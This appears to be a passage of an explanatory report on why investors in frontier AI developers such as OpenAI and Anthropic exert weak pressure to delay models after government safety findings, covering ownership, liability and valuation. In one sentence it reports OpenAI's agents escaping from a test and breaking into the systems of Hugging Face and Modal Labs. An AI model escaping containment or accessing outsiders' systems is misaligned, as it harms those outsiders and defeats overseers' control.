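# Why investor pressure on frontier AI developers responds weakly to safety warnings

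## Who owns the leading AI developers and what a safety warning asks of them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the West are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; xAI, which makes Grok; and Meta. The United States and Britain each have a government body that tests these models, sometimes before release, for dangerous abilities such as hacking into computer systems. Neither body can block a release. If one of them reports that a new model is dangerous, would the developer's shareholders make the company wait?

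There is reason to doubt that shareholders will press a developer to act on a safety warning, because of who they are, which of them have votes and what they want. They do have a financial stake, since they put up the money, a few of them own more than a tenth of the company, and a model that caused a disaster could cost them a great deal. But they may even want the model released sooner, in which case a developer that can ignore them is safer.

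An *official risk finding* is a public statement by a government body that a particular model poses a serious danger, without legal force to stop its release. A *government order* is a legally binding instruction to suspend, restrict or delay a model. A finding has an effect only if someone with influence over the developer believes it and acts on it, whereas an order cuts sales whether or not anyone believes the model is dangerous. An investor who sells after an order may be reacting only to the lost revenue, so a fall in the share price is poor evidence that shareholders would heed a finding.

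Shareholders can act in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman named exit and voice in 1970. *Exit* means selling a stake or refusing to invest new money. *Voice* means influencing a company by voting, suing, sitting on its board or talking to its managers. If enough holders sell, the share price falls, which reduces both what the company can get for new shares and the value of the shares its managers and staff already own. AI developers ought to feel this more than most companies, because they raise money constantly. Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic IPO won't be slowed by safety uproar* that "No frontier lab can just sit on the capital markets sidelines." But the pressure varies with how recently a company has raised money. Anthropic expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales of November 2026, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*, compared with about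 $70.7 billion of contractual commitments that fall due in the twelve months after September. For some time after a sale of that size, investors have little leverage from refusing to buy more shares.

### What the testing bodies may do

The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Under these terms CAISI may examine an unreleased model and receive information about it afterwards. It has no authority to approve, delay or block a release, as the website Tech Jack Solutions noted after reading the official text. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models with the developers' cooperation,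 and the government set it up as a research body without a regulator's powers.

Participation is voluntary, and Meta was not among the five companies with agreements in May. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). A result that goes only to the developer, however alarming, is not an official risk finding, and shareholders cannot respond to it. A testing body has some reason to resolve its concerns privately, because a developer that resented a public warning could decline to hand over its next model. It is hard to tell from outside how often this happens.

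### The owners in December 2026

| Developer | Listed on a stock exchange? | Who controls it | Largest outside holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and removes the directors | Microsoft, about 27% before a large share sale in March 2026 and probably less now; SoftBank, about 13% |
| Anthropic | Yes, since 19 November 2026 | Its seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects four of seven directors | Amazon, 14.6%; Google, 13.4%; neither has a vote on general matters |
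| Google DeepMind | Yes, as part of Alphabet | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through shares with extra votes | Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock |
| xAI | Yes, as part of SpaceX | Elon Musk | Funds and companies that bought before SpaceX listed |
| Meta | Yes | Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with extra votes | Fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock |

OpenAI's figures need the most care, because the company is private and publishes no regular list of owners. In October 2025, OpenAI put Microsoft's stake at roughly 27%, counting everything that could convert into shares. Game Industry Library (2026), a site that summarises company filings, gives the same figure, from Microsoft's report for the quarter to December. On 31 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that investors had committed another $122 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion including the new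 money. That investment would buy about 14% of the company, and a holder of 27% who bought nothing would drop to about 23%. Microsoft's stake today is probably between 20% and 30%.

In *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026), the Japanese investment group SoftBank said it expected a further $30 billion investment to bring its stake in OpenAI to about 13%. It paid the last $10 billion on 1 October and holds about that share, according to 每经网's *软银累计向OpenAI投资646亿美元 持股比例约13%* (2026), a Chinese news item on SoftBank's November results.

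None of these investors runs OpenAI. When the company reorganised in October 2025, its foundation kept control of the new for-profit arm (Fortune, 2025), although it owned only 26% of that arm. Employees and the other investors shared 47%, according to The American Bazaar. A committee of the foundation can stop a model from being released. OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had postponed the listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

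Anthropic went ahead, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November (Anthropic, 2026). The figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes come from the final prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They are now slightly too high, because the banks that ran the sale bought another 147 million shares, which reduced each stake by less than 0.2 percentage points. Amazon's stake could rise to 23.6% if it converted all the notes it holds into shares.

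Ownership is even more clearly separate from control at Anthropic than at OpenAI. The founders together own 12.6% of the company, less than either Amazon or Google, according to a post relayed in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026). But one special share gives them just over half of the general vote. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. Anthropic therefore calls itself a "controlled company" in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before trading began. This is the exchange's term for a company where a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors.

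Google DeepMind and xAI are parts of larger groups, and Meta has other large businesses besides AI. An investor who buys Alphabet shares to own part of Google DeepMind also buys into a search engine and an advertising business, and an investor in xAI also buys into rockets and satellites. A warning about one model therefore affects only part of the value of these shares. The shareholders also cannot outvote the founders. At all five developers, outside shareholders lack the votes to choose the board against the wishes of whoever controls it now.

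Some of the companies that own shares in Anthropic also compete with it or supply it. Google owns a large piece of Anthropic while its own laboratory competes with it. Microsoft, a major holder of OpenAI, also bought Anthropic shares in a $26 billion private sale alongside the listing. The other buyers were Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC, all of which supply Anthropic or the industry around it. If a testing body issued a finding against a Claude model, several of Anthropic's biggest shareholders would have their own sales to consider as well as the value of their stakes.

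### From a finding to a decision

For a finding to delay a release by way of the shareholders, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Investors learn of the finding.
2. They believe that it lowers the value of their stake.
3. They prefer a delay to a release.
4. They have the power to act, through exit or voice.
5. The people who decide on the release give way.

The response weakens if any step fails. If each of the five steps had a 70% chance of succeeding once the earlier ones had, the full sequence would succeed about 17% of the time (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The 70% figure is invented, and in practice some shareholders may act while others do not. But the calculation shows how the response can be weak even if no one is indifferent or foolish.

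A finding is public by definition, but for investors, learning of it also means knowing which model it concerns, how serious the danger is and what the developer has done about it since. The developer holds most of that information. A listed company has disclosure duties that a private one does not. Primack suggested in September that Anthropic might defend its listing by arguing that being a listed company brings transparency, and that transparency improves safety. If that is right, Anthropic's shareholders now have a better chance than OpenAI's of passing this first test.

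An investor can believe a safety warning without expecting to lose money. If a model helps a criminal attack a hospital, the harm falls on the hospital and its patients. Shareholders lose money only if a court or regulator makes the developer pay, or if customers leave. In September 2026, within days of the heads of several developers saying that the field was moving too fast, Primack saw no change from the week before in Anthropic's business or in investors' eagerness to buy. This is one reporter's early assessment, based partly on unnamed sources, and it concerned a general warning. Investors might react more strongly to a finding about a named model.

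An investor who expects a release to lose her money may still want it if she expects waiting to lose her more. Suppose she thinks releasing now will cost 5% of her stake's value, through likely lawsuits and lost trust, and waiting three months will cost 8%, through lost sales and ground lost to rivals. She can accept the finding in full and still vote for release. Several observers think most investors lean this way. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that investors could put a price on risk but more often reward speed, and that companies can't slow down because of the money already committed to computing. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School made a similar point about Anthropic to NPR, saying that if it makes safety decisions that hurt profits, its share price will react and investors will have reasons to press the company.

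Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. This leaves the company free to put safety ahead of sales. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* raised the possibility that some investors would value the shares lower because of this legal form.

All of this is argument and expert opinion rather than measured prices, and not all of it points to the same conclusion. Primack mentioned what he called a cynical case that slower development could improve Anthropic's finances by reducing its spending on computing. A developer with popular models on sale may lose little by holding the next one back for a few weeks. The cost of a delay depends on its length, what rivals do in the meantime, and how much of the spending the developer can postpone.

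The ownership arrangements in the table matter most for investors' power to act. Anthropic's largest outside holders cannot vote on general matters, and the holders who can vote are a minority by design. They can still exit or try to persuade the company, but exit also has limits, some of them contractual. SoftBank signed for its $30 billion investment in February 2026 and paid it in three instalments. The last was weeks away at the time of September's alarm, and the agreement appears to have let SoftBank withdraw only if the customary closing conditions were not met.

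The last group is the executives who make the decisions. When Anthropic listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take as long as safety requires to train and release models. "We will not bend to either business nor political pressure," he said, according to NPR. This independence is reassuring if shareholders want speed, but it would also protect managers from shareholders who wanted more caution than they did. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that outside reviewers at most laboratories can ask questions, give warnings or publish their findings, but cannot stop a decision. Shareholders without votes are in much the same position, except that they can also sell their shares.

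A weak response from shareholders does not mean that a dangerous model will be released. Managers may hold it back on their own judgement, as may OpenAI's foundation or the directors whom Anthropic's trust elects. The five steps are also not equally safe to strengthen. Giving shareholders more votes would make a finding count for more if they prefer a delay, but if they prefer a release, it would let them overrule a board that wanted to wait. Whether shareholder power is worth having after a warning therefore depends on how the warning and a delay would each affect the value of a stake.

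## How a warning changes the value of a stake

A shareholder who cares only about money gains from a delay when:

(fall in the probability of disaster) × (loss borne by the company) > cost of delay

The fall in probability is how much waiting reduces the chance of a disaster, for instance because engineers use the time to repair a fault or add safeguards. The loss borne by the company is the value it would lose in a disaster through damages, fines and departing customers, which cannot exceed its total value. The *cost of delay* is the value the developer loses by releasing later. Part of this is the revenue the new model would have earned during the wait. The rest comes from customers and staff who move to a competitor in the meantime and do not come back.

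Investors learn from an official risk finding how dangerous a model is now, but to judge whether a delay is financially worthwhile, they also need to know how much safer the model would be afterward. An investor who accepts that a model carries a 5% chance of disaster has no financial reason to wait three months if she thinks the chance will still be 5% then. So a finding that identifies a fault engineers can repair gives shareholders a better reason to delay than one that only reports an alarming ability.

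### A worked illustration

These figures are invented. A developer is worth $1,000 billion. Its new model could cause a disaster that does $10,000 billion of damage, and delaying the model by a few months would cut the chance of this by one percentage point. The delay would cost the developer $10 billion in sales and another $30 billion from losing its lead over competitors.

If the disaster happens, the shareholders lose their entire $1,000 billion stake in the company. Avoiding a 1% chance of that is worth $10 billion to them. The delay costs them $40 billion, so they do better if the company releases the model at once.

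If every rival also waits, nobody overtakes the developer and the $30 billion loss disappears. The shareholders then gain $10 billion and lose $10 billion.

For society as a whole, the delay is worth 1% of the full $10,000 billion, or $100 billion. The cost is only the $10 billion in lost sales, used here as a rough measure of what customers miss. The lost lead doesn't add to this cost because it passes to rivals, whose owners gain what the developer's owners lose.

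| Whose money ($ billion) | Gain from delay | Cost of delay | Net | Smallest fall in risk that justifies a delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's shareholders, if rivals release | 10 | 40 | −30 | 4 percentage points |
| The developer's shareholders, if rivals also wait | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 percentage point |
| Society | 100 | 10 | +90 | 0.1 percentage points |

The last column is the most useful for thinking about warnings. If a finding persuaded everyone that a delay would cut the risk by two percentage points, that reduction would be twenty times what is needed to justify the delay for society, but the shareholders of a developer with active rivals would still prefer to release.

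A rival might release a model with the same dangerous ability during the delay. Criminals could then use the rival's model instead, so the delay would cut the chance of disaster by only half a percentage point. Society's gain would fall to $50 billion, still five times what the delay costs society. The effect on the developer's shareholders depends on how a disaster would hurt them. If they would lose money through lawsuits, the delay spares them as much expected loss as before, because victims cannot sue the developer over another company's model. If a disaster would hurt all AI companies alike, through bans or a general loss of trust, the shareholders' gain falls to $5 billion, while the delay still costs them $40 billion.

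Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that more than 1,200 staff at the leading developers signed a petition urging Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development. The signatories said that competitive pressure prevents any lab from slowing down alone.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. The illustration meets only the first condition. Releasing pays more whatever the rival does, because a developer that releases while its rival waits takes the lead, and one that waits while its rival releases loses it. But if both wait, their shareholders only break even. An agreement to wait would therefore remove the shareholders' reason to oppose a delay without giving them a reason to campaign for one. It would also need to cover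 Chinese developers to save the whole $30 billion. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, has rejected a pause because he says China would not join it, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

### Harm that shareholders do not pay for

Limited liability caps the shareholders' loss at $1,000 billion. If damages exceed what a company owns, it goes bankrupt and the victims cannot recover the rest, because the law does not let them claim the shareholders' homes and savings.

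Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how such a ceiling affects precautions. Someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that makes him liable for $100,000 exactly like one that makes him liable for $30,000, because he loses $30,000 either way. In Shavell's larger example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the company's expected penalty is much smaller than the expected harm.

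In his model, a person takes care at a cost of *x*, and the chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises. If an accident does harm *ℓ*, the best level of care for society minimises *x + p(x)ℓ*. But a risk-neutral person who has no insurance and owns only *y* can lose no more than *y*, so he minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. When *y* is smaller than *ℓ* he takes too little care, and if *y* is small enough he takes none. In the illustration *y* is a tenth of *ℓ*, so the shareholders count each dollar of harm avoided as ten cents.

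This result applies to strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that this gives people with limited assets a stronger reason to take care, because enough care frees them from liability. Suppose the chance of disaster is 3% with an immediate release and 2% after a delay. Under strict liability, the delay saves shareholders an expected 1% of $1,000 billion, or $10 billion, as before. Under negligence, it saves them an expected 3%, or $30 billion, if a court would accept the delay as sufficient care.

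An official risk finding could matter a good deal, because a developer that released a model against a public warning would struggle to persuade a court that it could not have foreseen the danger. Even so, the $30 billion saving is less than $40 billion, and the real saving may be even smaller, since victims have to show that this particular model caused their loss.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked whether each large developer could survive being held liable for $20 billion of harm, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could absorb the loss. Several start-ups would probably go bankrupt. Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might survive by raising more money, provided the liability did not scare off their investors.

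His figures date from mid-2025, when investors valued Anthropic at about $60 billion, and are now badly out of date. In November 2026, the company set out IPO terms that valued it at $1.4 trillion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation*). A $20 billion judgment would take about a sixth of the $117 billion it expects to keep from its share sales. Much of that money is already committed, though. The journalist Rajiv Singh, in *Is Anthropic Worth $1 Trillion—or $1.3 Trillion?*, put the company's infrastructure commitments at nearly $901 billion.

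The largest developers can probably pay for a disaster that costs tens of billions of dollars, but none could pay for one that costs $10,000 billion. This difference matters less than it seems, because on the illustration's figures society would not want a delay to reduce the risk of the smaller disaster either. Cutting the chance of a $20 billion disaster by one percentage point is worth $200 million, far less than the $10 billion of lost sales. Society begins to want a delay when the damage passes $1,000 billion, which is also the point at which the developer can no longer pay and its shareholders stop counting further harm.

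Many writers treat this inability to pay as the main reason that developers take too little care. Benjamin Gil Friedman, writing for Lawfare, lists it as one of three causes, along with the race between developers and slow regulation. Trout had taken a similar view in earlier work and was surprised to give it up. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not behave very differently, and concludes that the race for market share has more effect. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has a professional interest in the subject, but this conclusion does not obviously serve it.

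### What investors are paying for

In the illustration, the lost lead costs three times as much as the lost sales. The real ratio depends on how much of a developer's valuation comes from expected future sales, and for Anthropic most of it does. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (2026) reported in August that investors were valuing the company on its revenue two years ahead, which is further ahead than Wall Street usually looks. Anthropic projected 2028 revenue of $190 billion to $200 billion, while its last published run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) was $47 billion.

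A valuation of $1.4 trillion is about 30 times that run rate and about seven times the projected revenue for 2028. If investors keep paying seven times projected revenue, each $1 billion they cut from the projection lowers the company's value by $7 billion. A cut of only about $4 billion, or 2%, would match the $30 billion loss from the lost lead in the illustration.

Lost sales are small by comparison. ION Analytics, a financial news service, gave a later run rate of $65 billion for the end of July, or about $16 billion in three months. A delayed model would account for only part of those sales, because the company's existing models would stay on the market.

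Investors also have reason to think a lead will not last. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are pushing down the price of using AI by 30% to 50% a year. At 40% a year, the price customers will pay for a given level of ability falls by about 12% in three months. A developer that delays a release by three months will face cheaper products that have come closer to matching its model.

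Commentary on Anthropic's listing focused largely on growth and beating rivals. The data company PitchBook (2026) wrote that the $965 billion valuation of Anthropic's last private funding round "prices a specific path, not a margin threshold". The industry newsletter SemiAnalysis called it a "base-case possibility" that Anthropic would become the first company worth $6 trillion if it kept executing well, and thought Anthropic could put heavy pressure on OpenAI. SemiAnalysis is enthusiastic about the company, so its forecast is better evidence of the case investors were hearing than of what Anthropic is worth.

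A high valuation raises the amount shareholders can lose, so it does not by itself push them towards release. If the developer in the illustration were worth $2,000 billion and its lead were worth twice as much, the gain from a delay would double to $20 billion and the loss from giving up the lead would double to $60 billion. The pressure to release depends on the proportion of the company's value that comes from staying ahead. A developer whose customers found it hard to leave could be worth just as much and lose little more than the $10 billion of sales by delaying.

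Trout points out that a start-up spending more than it earns may lose its investors' support if it misses its growth targets, and may then have to close or sell itself to owners who will push for faster growth. Its managers can expect to face that danger within a year or two, whereas a ruinous lawsuit is rare and hard to predict.

All of these are inferences from how investors value the companies, and the figures also move a great deal for other reasons. In August, Gerut (2026) reported that some of Anthropic's backers expected it to list at $2 trillion or more. Three months later, the terms were $600 billion lower, which is twenty times the size of the lost lead in the illustration. To measure the cost of a lost lead directly, one would want a company that earns nearly all its revenue from AI models, has listed shares, and holds a model back for safety alone. Anthropic has met the first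 two requirements only since 19 November. At Alphabet or Meta, the other businesses would hide most of the effect.

### Shareholders who also own the rivals and the victims

The shareholder discussed so far owns only the developer, but most large investors own shares in other companies too. A *diversified shareholder*, such as an index or pension fund, owns small parts of most listed companies. In June 2023 institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and many have a legal duty to spread their investments.

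Suppose that $4,000 billion of the damage from the disaster would fall on listed companies, including the developer. A one-point cut in the risk is then worth $40 billion to those companies together, while the delay loses them $10 billion in sales. If the developer's rivals are also listed, the $30 billion lead only moves from one listed company to another. An investor that owns the same percentage of every listed company should therefore want the delay, even if a rival's release halves the gain to $20 billion. To break even, this investor needs the delay to cut the risk by a quarter of a point, compared with four points for someone who owns only the developer.

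In *Externalities and Corporate Objectives in a World with Diversified Shareholder/Consumers* (1996), Hansen and Lott argued that when companies affect one another's value, diversified shareholders want each company to maximise the value of the whole portfolio rather than its own, and so to count the harm it does to other firms. According to *A Hard Look at Portfolio-Focused Stewardship* (2024), a growing number of scholars have concluded that index fund managers should press companies to do this.

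Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, applied the idea to climate change. She imagined that BlackRock forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and that each company's shares fell by 20% as a result. BlackRock would lose $6.3 billion on the two holdings. Using an economic model of climate damage, she estimated that the rest of its portfolio would avoid $9.7 billion of harm, so BlackRock would gain overall. Condon calls the exercise an oversimplification, but notes that by 2019 some 360 institutions with $34 trillion in assets had pledged to press companies for lower emissions. They usually argued that the cuts would benefit the oil companies themselves, which makes their motives hard to establish.

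The theory might fit an AI accident even better than it fits climate change, because an accident could hurt companies in every industry at once, including other AI developers. Trout compares the effect on other developers to the Three Mile Island accident, which hurt the reputation of the whole nuclear industry. Even so, the index funds have not become allies of the testing bodies.

A delay costs diversified shareholders more if the developer's lead passes to a private rival. If it passes to OpenAI, they keep only the part that belongs to its listed owners, Microsoft and SoftBank, which together hold a little over a third. About $19 billion of the $30 billion leaves their portfolio, raising the cost of the delay from $10 billion to $29 billion. They still gain overall if the delay cuts the risk by a full point. If it cuts the risk by half a point, they gain $20 billion but lose $29 billion,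 so they should prefer a release.

Index funds also have a large financial interest in AI. Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on expectations about it. If a finding led investors to doubt the whole industry rather than one model, a 1% fall in those shares would cost an index fund about 0.4% of its holdings. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita, 2021) found a similar bias on climate change. It examined 167 index funds with shares in ExxonMobil and showed that they had too much of their money in energy companies, large companies and rich countries to bear the full cost of global warming.

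Tallarita calculates that a fund owning 1% of the economy and discounting the future at 2% a year should pay up to $777 million today to prevent $1 trillion of climate losses in 2150. At 7%, which is closer to the rate private investors use, it should pay $1.6 million. Discounting reduces the fund's incentive much less if the danger is near. If the loss were three years away, the same fund should pay about $9.4 billion at the lower rate and $8.2 billion at the higher one.

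His point about fund managers applies unchanged to AI. They compete on low fees, and the benefits of pressing a company go to every fund, including those that did no work. In the illustration, the delay raises the value of all listed companies by $30 billion. If one manager's funds held 5% of the market, its clients would gain $1.5 billion. At an annual fee of 0.05%, the manager's own income would rise by $750,000, which would not pay for many AI safety specialists. The manager may also run a technology fund whose investors would lose from the delay.

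The people who control the companies have even less reason to think about other firms. Dharmapala and Khanna (2023), in *Controlling Externalities*, measured how much of a controlling shareholder's personal wealth was in shares of the company she controlled. Across 25 large technology firms, the proportion ranged from about 50% to nearly 100%, and it was above 90% for Amazon and Facebook. In principle, shares with extra votes let a founder sell most of her stake, keep control, and invest the proceeds across the market, so that she would care about the harm her company did to others. Few founders do this, perhaps because they are too optimistic about their own firms or want to defer tax.

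Controllers' concentrated holdings matter so much because the benefit of a delay is spread thinly across the whole market. Suppose all listed companies are worth $60 trillion, and a delay raises that by 0.05%, or $30 billion, but lowers the developer's value by 3%. A controller with half her wealth in the developer and half in an index fund would lose 1.5% of her wealth on the developer and gain 0.025% on the fund.

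Diversified shareholders have also turned to the courts. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, sued Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors for running the company in ways that raised its profits but damaged the wider economy, and so hurt diversified shareholders. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, the judge, Laster (2024), dismissed the case and held that directors of Delaware corporations owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, unless its charter provides otherwise. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on the ruling, describes the result as unsurprising but raises the concern that its broad wording might cast doubt on what boards may still do by choice.

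These replies do not refute the theory. A diversified shareholder who believed a delay would cut the risk by one point would have good reason to want one, even if the whole lead went to OpenAI. But her fund manager has little reason to act for her, and the founders who would have to agree to a delay stand to lose from it.

### What analysts said about September's warnings

The argument also assumes that investors believe the probability. In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Peck asked market professionals what they thought of such warnings in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026).

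Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the ratings company S&P, said that investors did not care, and that the question of whether a company might end civilisation tended not to come up in his meetings. He may have meant that investors think the danger is remote, but they could also take it seriously and still not use it to choose investments. If civilisation ends, every share is worthless, so the possibility gives an investor no reason to choose one company over another. She also cannot buy protection, because nobody would be left to pay her. Hubinger's figure was for AI as a whole. A few months' delay by one developer might change that figure very little, and the condition for preferring a delay takes in only the change, not the whole figure.

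Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence suggested that danger could be good for business. If AI is a serious threat, he reasoned, companies and governments must buy AI to defend themselves, where before they could choose not to. He also thought the attention was useful. "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow," he said, referring to the meetings at which a company promotes its shares before listing.

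Singh was talking about AI in general, but his argument could apply to a single model whose dangerous ability is also a selling point. In April Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos, then unreleased, had taught itself to find security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. A criminal would want that ability, and so would any company trying to fix its own software. If a testing body publicly confirmed the ability, some customers might want the model more, and each month of delay would cost the developer more in lost sales.

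Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the financial firm Siebert, was worried about operational failures, which he considered a more realistic way for an AI accident to hurt a portfolio than the end of humanity. He cited CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after it sent out a faulty software update.

Malek's example fits Trout's distinction between accidents that hurt a company's customers and accidents that hurt outsiders. OpenAI's agents harmed outsiders in July, when they escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Customers can punish the company themselves, but outsiders mostly have to go to court. Shareholders might therefore react more strongly to a finding that a model deletes its users' files than to a finding that it helps terrorists make a weapon, although the second danger is far worse.

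The investor Paul Kedrosky told Peck that opinions were "all over the map". Some investors feared that so much talk of doom would lead the White House to take a stake in the company, which would reduce the value of everyone else's. They could fear the government's response to a warning without believing the warning.

Peck quoted only four people, two of them analysts who do not speak for any large shareholder, and the warnings they discussed came from a company's own staff, not a testing body. Her article also appeared four days before the 14 September share sell-off. Still, it agrees with an opinion article in Institutional Investor, which observes that large asset owners have mostly made the more familiar problems with AI part of their usual checks on how companies are run. Catastrophic harm from advanced systems is a separate category and raises more technical questions. A pension fund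 can therefore have an AI policy but nobody who could judge whether three months of extra work would make a dangerous model safer.

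## What investors in private developers can see and do

Shareholders who decide that a delay would protect their money have fewer ways to bring one about in a private company than in a listed one. Of the five developers, only OpenAI is still private, though Anthropic was private until November 2026.

### Why a private stake is hard to sell

When a testing body publishes a finding about a listed company, managers can see from the share price within the hour how much investors think it will cost the company. OpenAI's shares get a new price only when the company or its staff sell some, roughly twice a year since early 2025. If a finding had come out at the start of December 2025, the latest price would have been two months old, and investors would not have agreed on the next one until the end of February. Mutual funds also estimate the value of their private shares, and brokers match a few buyers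 with sellers, but managers can dismiss a fund's estimate more easily than a fall on the Nasdaq.

An investor who wants to sell shares also needs the company's permission. OpenAI warned the public in August 2025 that it would not recognise sales made without its written consent, and that shares bought without it would be worth nothing to the buyer. Many start-ups also reserve the right to buy the shares themselves at the price an outsider has offered, which lets them control who becomes a shareholder while the seller still gets the same price.

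American securities law gives private companies a reason to keep control over share transfers. A company with more than $10 million in assets must start publishing regular reports once it has 2,000 direct shareholders, or 500 who do not meet the law's tests of wealth or expertise. Staff paid in shares mostly do not count. If every transfer needs the company's approval, it can keep the number of shareholders below these limits.

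Pooled vehicles are funds or companies that hold shares on behalf of many people. Each normally counts as a single shareholder, which keeps the developer's shareholder count down. Investors own part of the vehicle, not the shares themselves, so its manager holds any voting or information rights. When OpenAI raised money in March 2026, more than $3 billion came from individuals through their banks, which commonly pool clients' money for such deals. OpenAI also announced that several exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest would hold its shares. An investor in one of these funds can sell on any trading day, but she would also be selling her stake in the fund's other holdings, and the sale would have little effect on OpenAI.

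Investors can still refuse to provide new money, but this works only if nobody else will provide it. In August 2025 the New York Times reported that investors had offered about five times the $8.3 billion OpenAI sought in one part of its funding, and that some early backers were annoyed at how few shares they got. At that level of demand, investors offering about four-fifths of the money could have withdrawn over safety and OpenAI would still have sold every share.

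### A funding round: March 2026

A large funding round begins with private talks. Investors study the company's accounts and contracts and negotiate the price. In the round that closed in March 2026, they agreed to value OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment. A safety finding would have given investors the most leverage during these talks, because nobody had yet committed to a deal. They could have asked for a lower price or a safety condition, or declined to invest.

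The three largest investors signed on 27 February, with Amazon committing $50 billion and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. If an investor learns something alarming after signing, whether it can withdraw depends on the contract. Such contracts usually allow withdrawal if the company's statements about itself prove false, or if something badly damages the business before the investor pays. An alarming finding that led to no ban, lawsuit or loss of customers would probably not be enough.

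OpenAI's funding round closed on 31 March with $122 billion in commitments. The company's announcement covers products, computing and growth, and mentions no safety condition. Some of the money had not yet been paid, and investors who still owe part of their commitment may have a second chance to object.

According to GeekWire's reading of Amazon's filings, Amazon had to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March and may invest another $35 billion at any time until the end of 2028. It must invest the $35 billion if OpenAI lists on the stock market or reaches a milestone that is redacted in the published contract. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes the milestone as technological. If that is right, the contract's only known performance target rewards OpenAI for advancing its technology, and a long enough delay could make OpenAI miss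 the deadline.

Amazon's obligation to buy the remaining shares matters most when confidence in OpenAI is low. As long as OpenAI is worth more than it was in March, Amazon has good reason to buy them anyway. If a finding frightened investors and the value fell below the March price, Amazon would no longer want the shares, but the contract could force it to buy them. The agreement therefore partly protects OpenAI from the loss of confidence that would otherwise give its investors leverage.

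Amazon may be able to avoid the purchase. The events that would end its obligation and the conditions that must hold before it buys are also blacked out, and either could include something about safety. A notice at the top of the contract, attached to Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), states that the omitted information "is not material". In Amazon's view, then, its own shareholders do not need the information to judge Amazon, which is worth far more than its stake in OpenAI.

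### An employee share sale: October 2025

Employees of private developers receive much of their pay in shares, and their companies periodically arrange for outsiders to buy some of them. In October 2025 OpenAI's current and former staff sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. OpenAI agreed a price with the buyers, which included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and the fund manager T. Rowe Price. It then sent an offer to everyone who had held shares for at least two years, and each person decided how many to sell. US rules require such offers to stay open for at least 20 working days. The company receives none of the money from the sale.

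If a finding is published during those weeks, buyers might ask for a lower price and staff might sell more shares. Buyers might also sue later if the company knew about a serious test result and hid it, because the law against securities fraud covers private sales too. Staff know better than any buyer how the models behave, so their decisions about selling contain information about risk, but only the company and the buyers see those decisions promptly.

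CNBC reported that OpenAI had allowed sales of up to $10.3 billion, so staff sold less than two-thirds of what they could. They probably kept the rest because they expected the price to rise, and within five months it had risen by 46%. Their decision to keep shares therefore isn't good evidence that they thought the models were safe.

### What large investors are told

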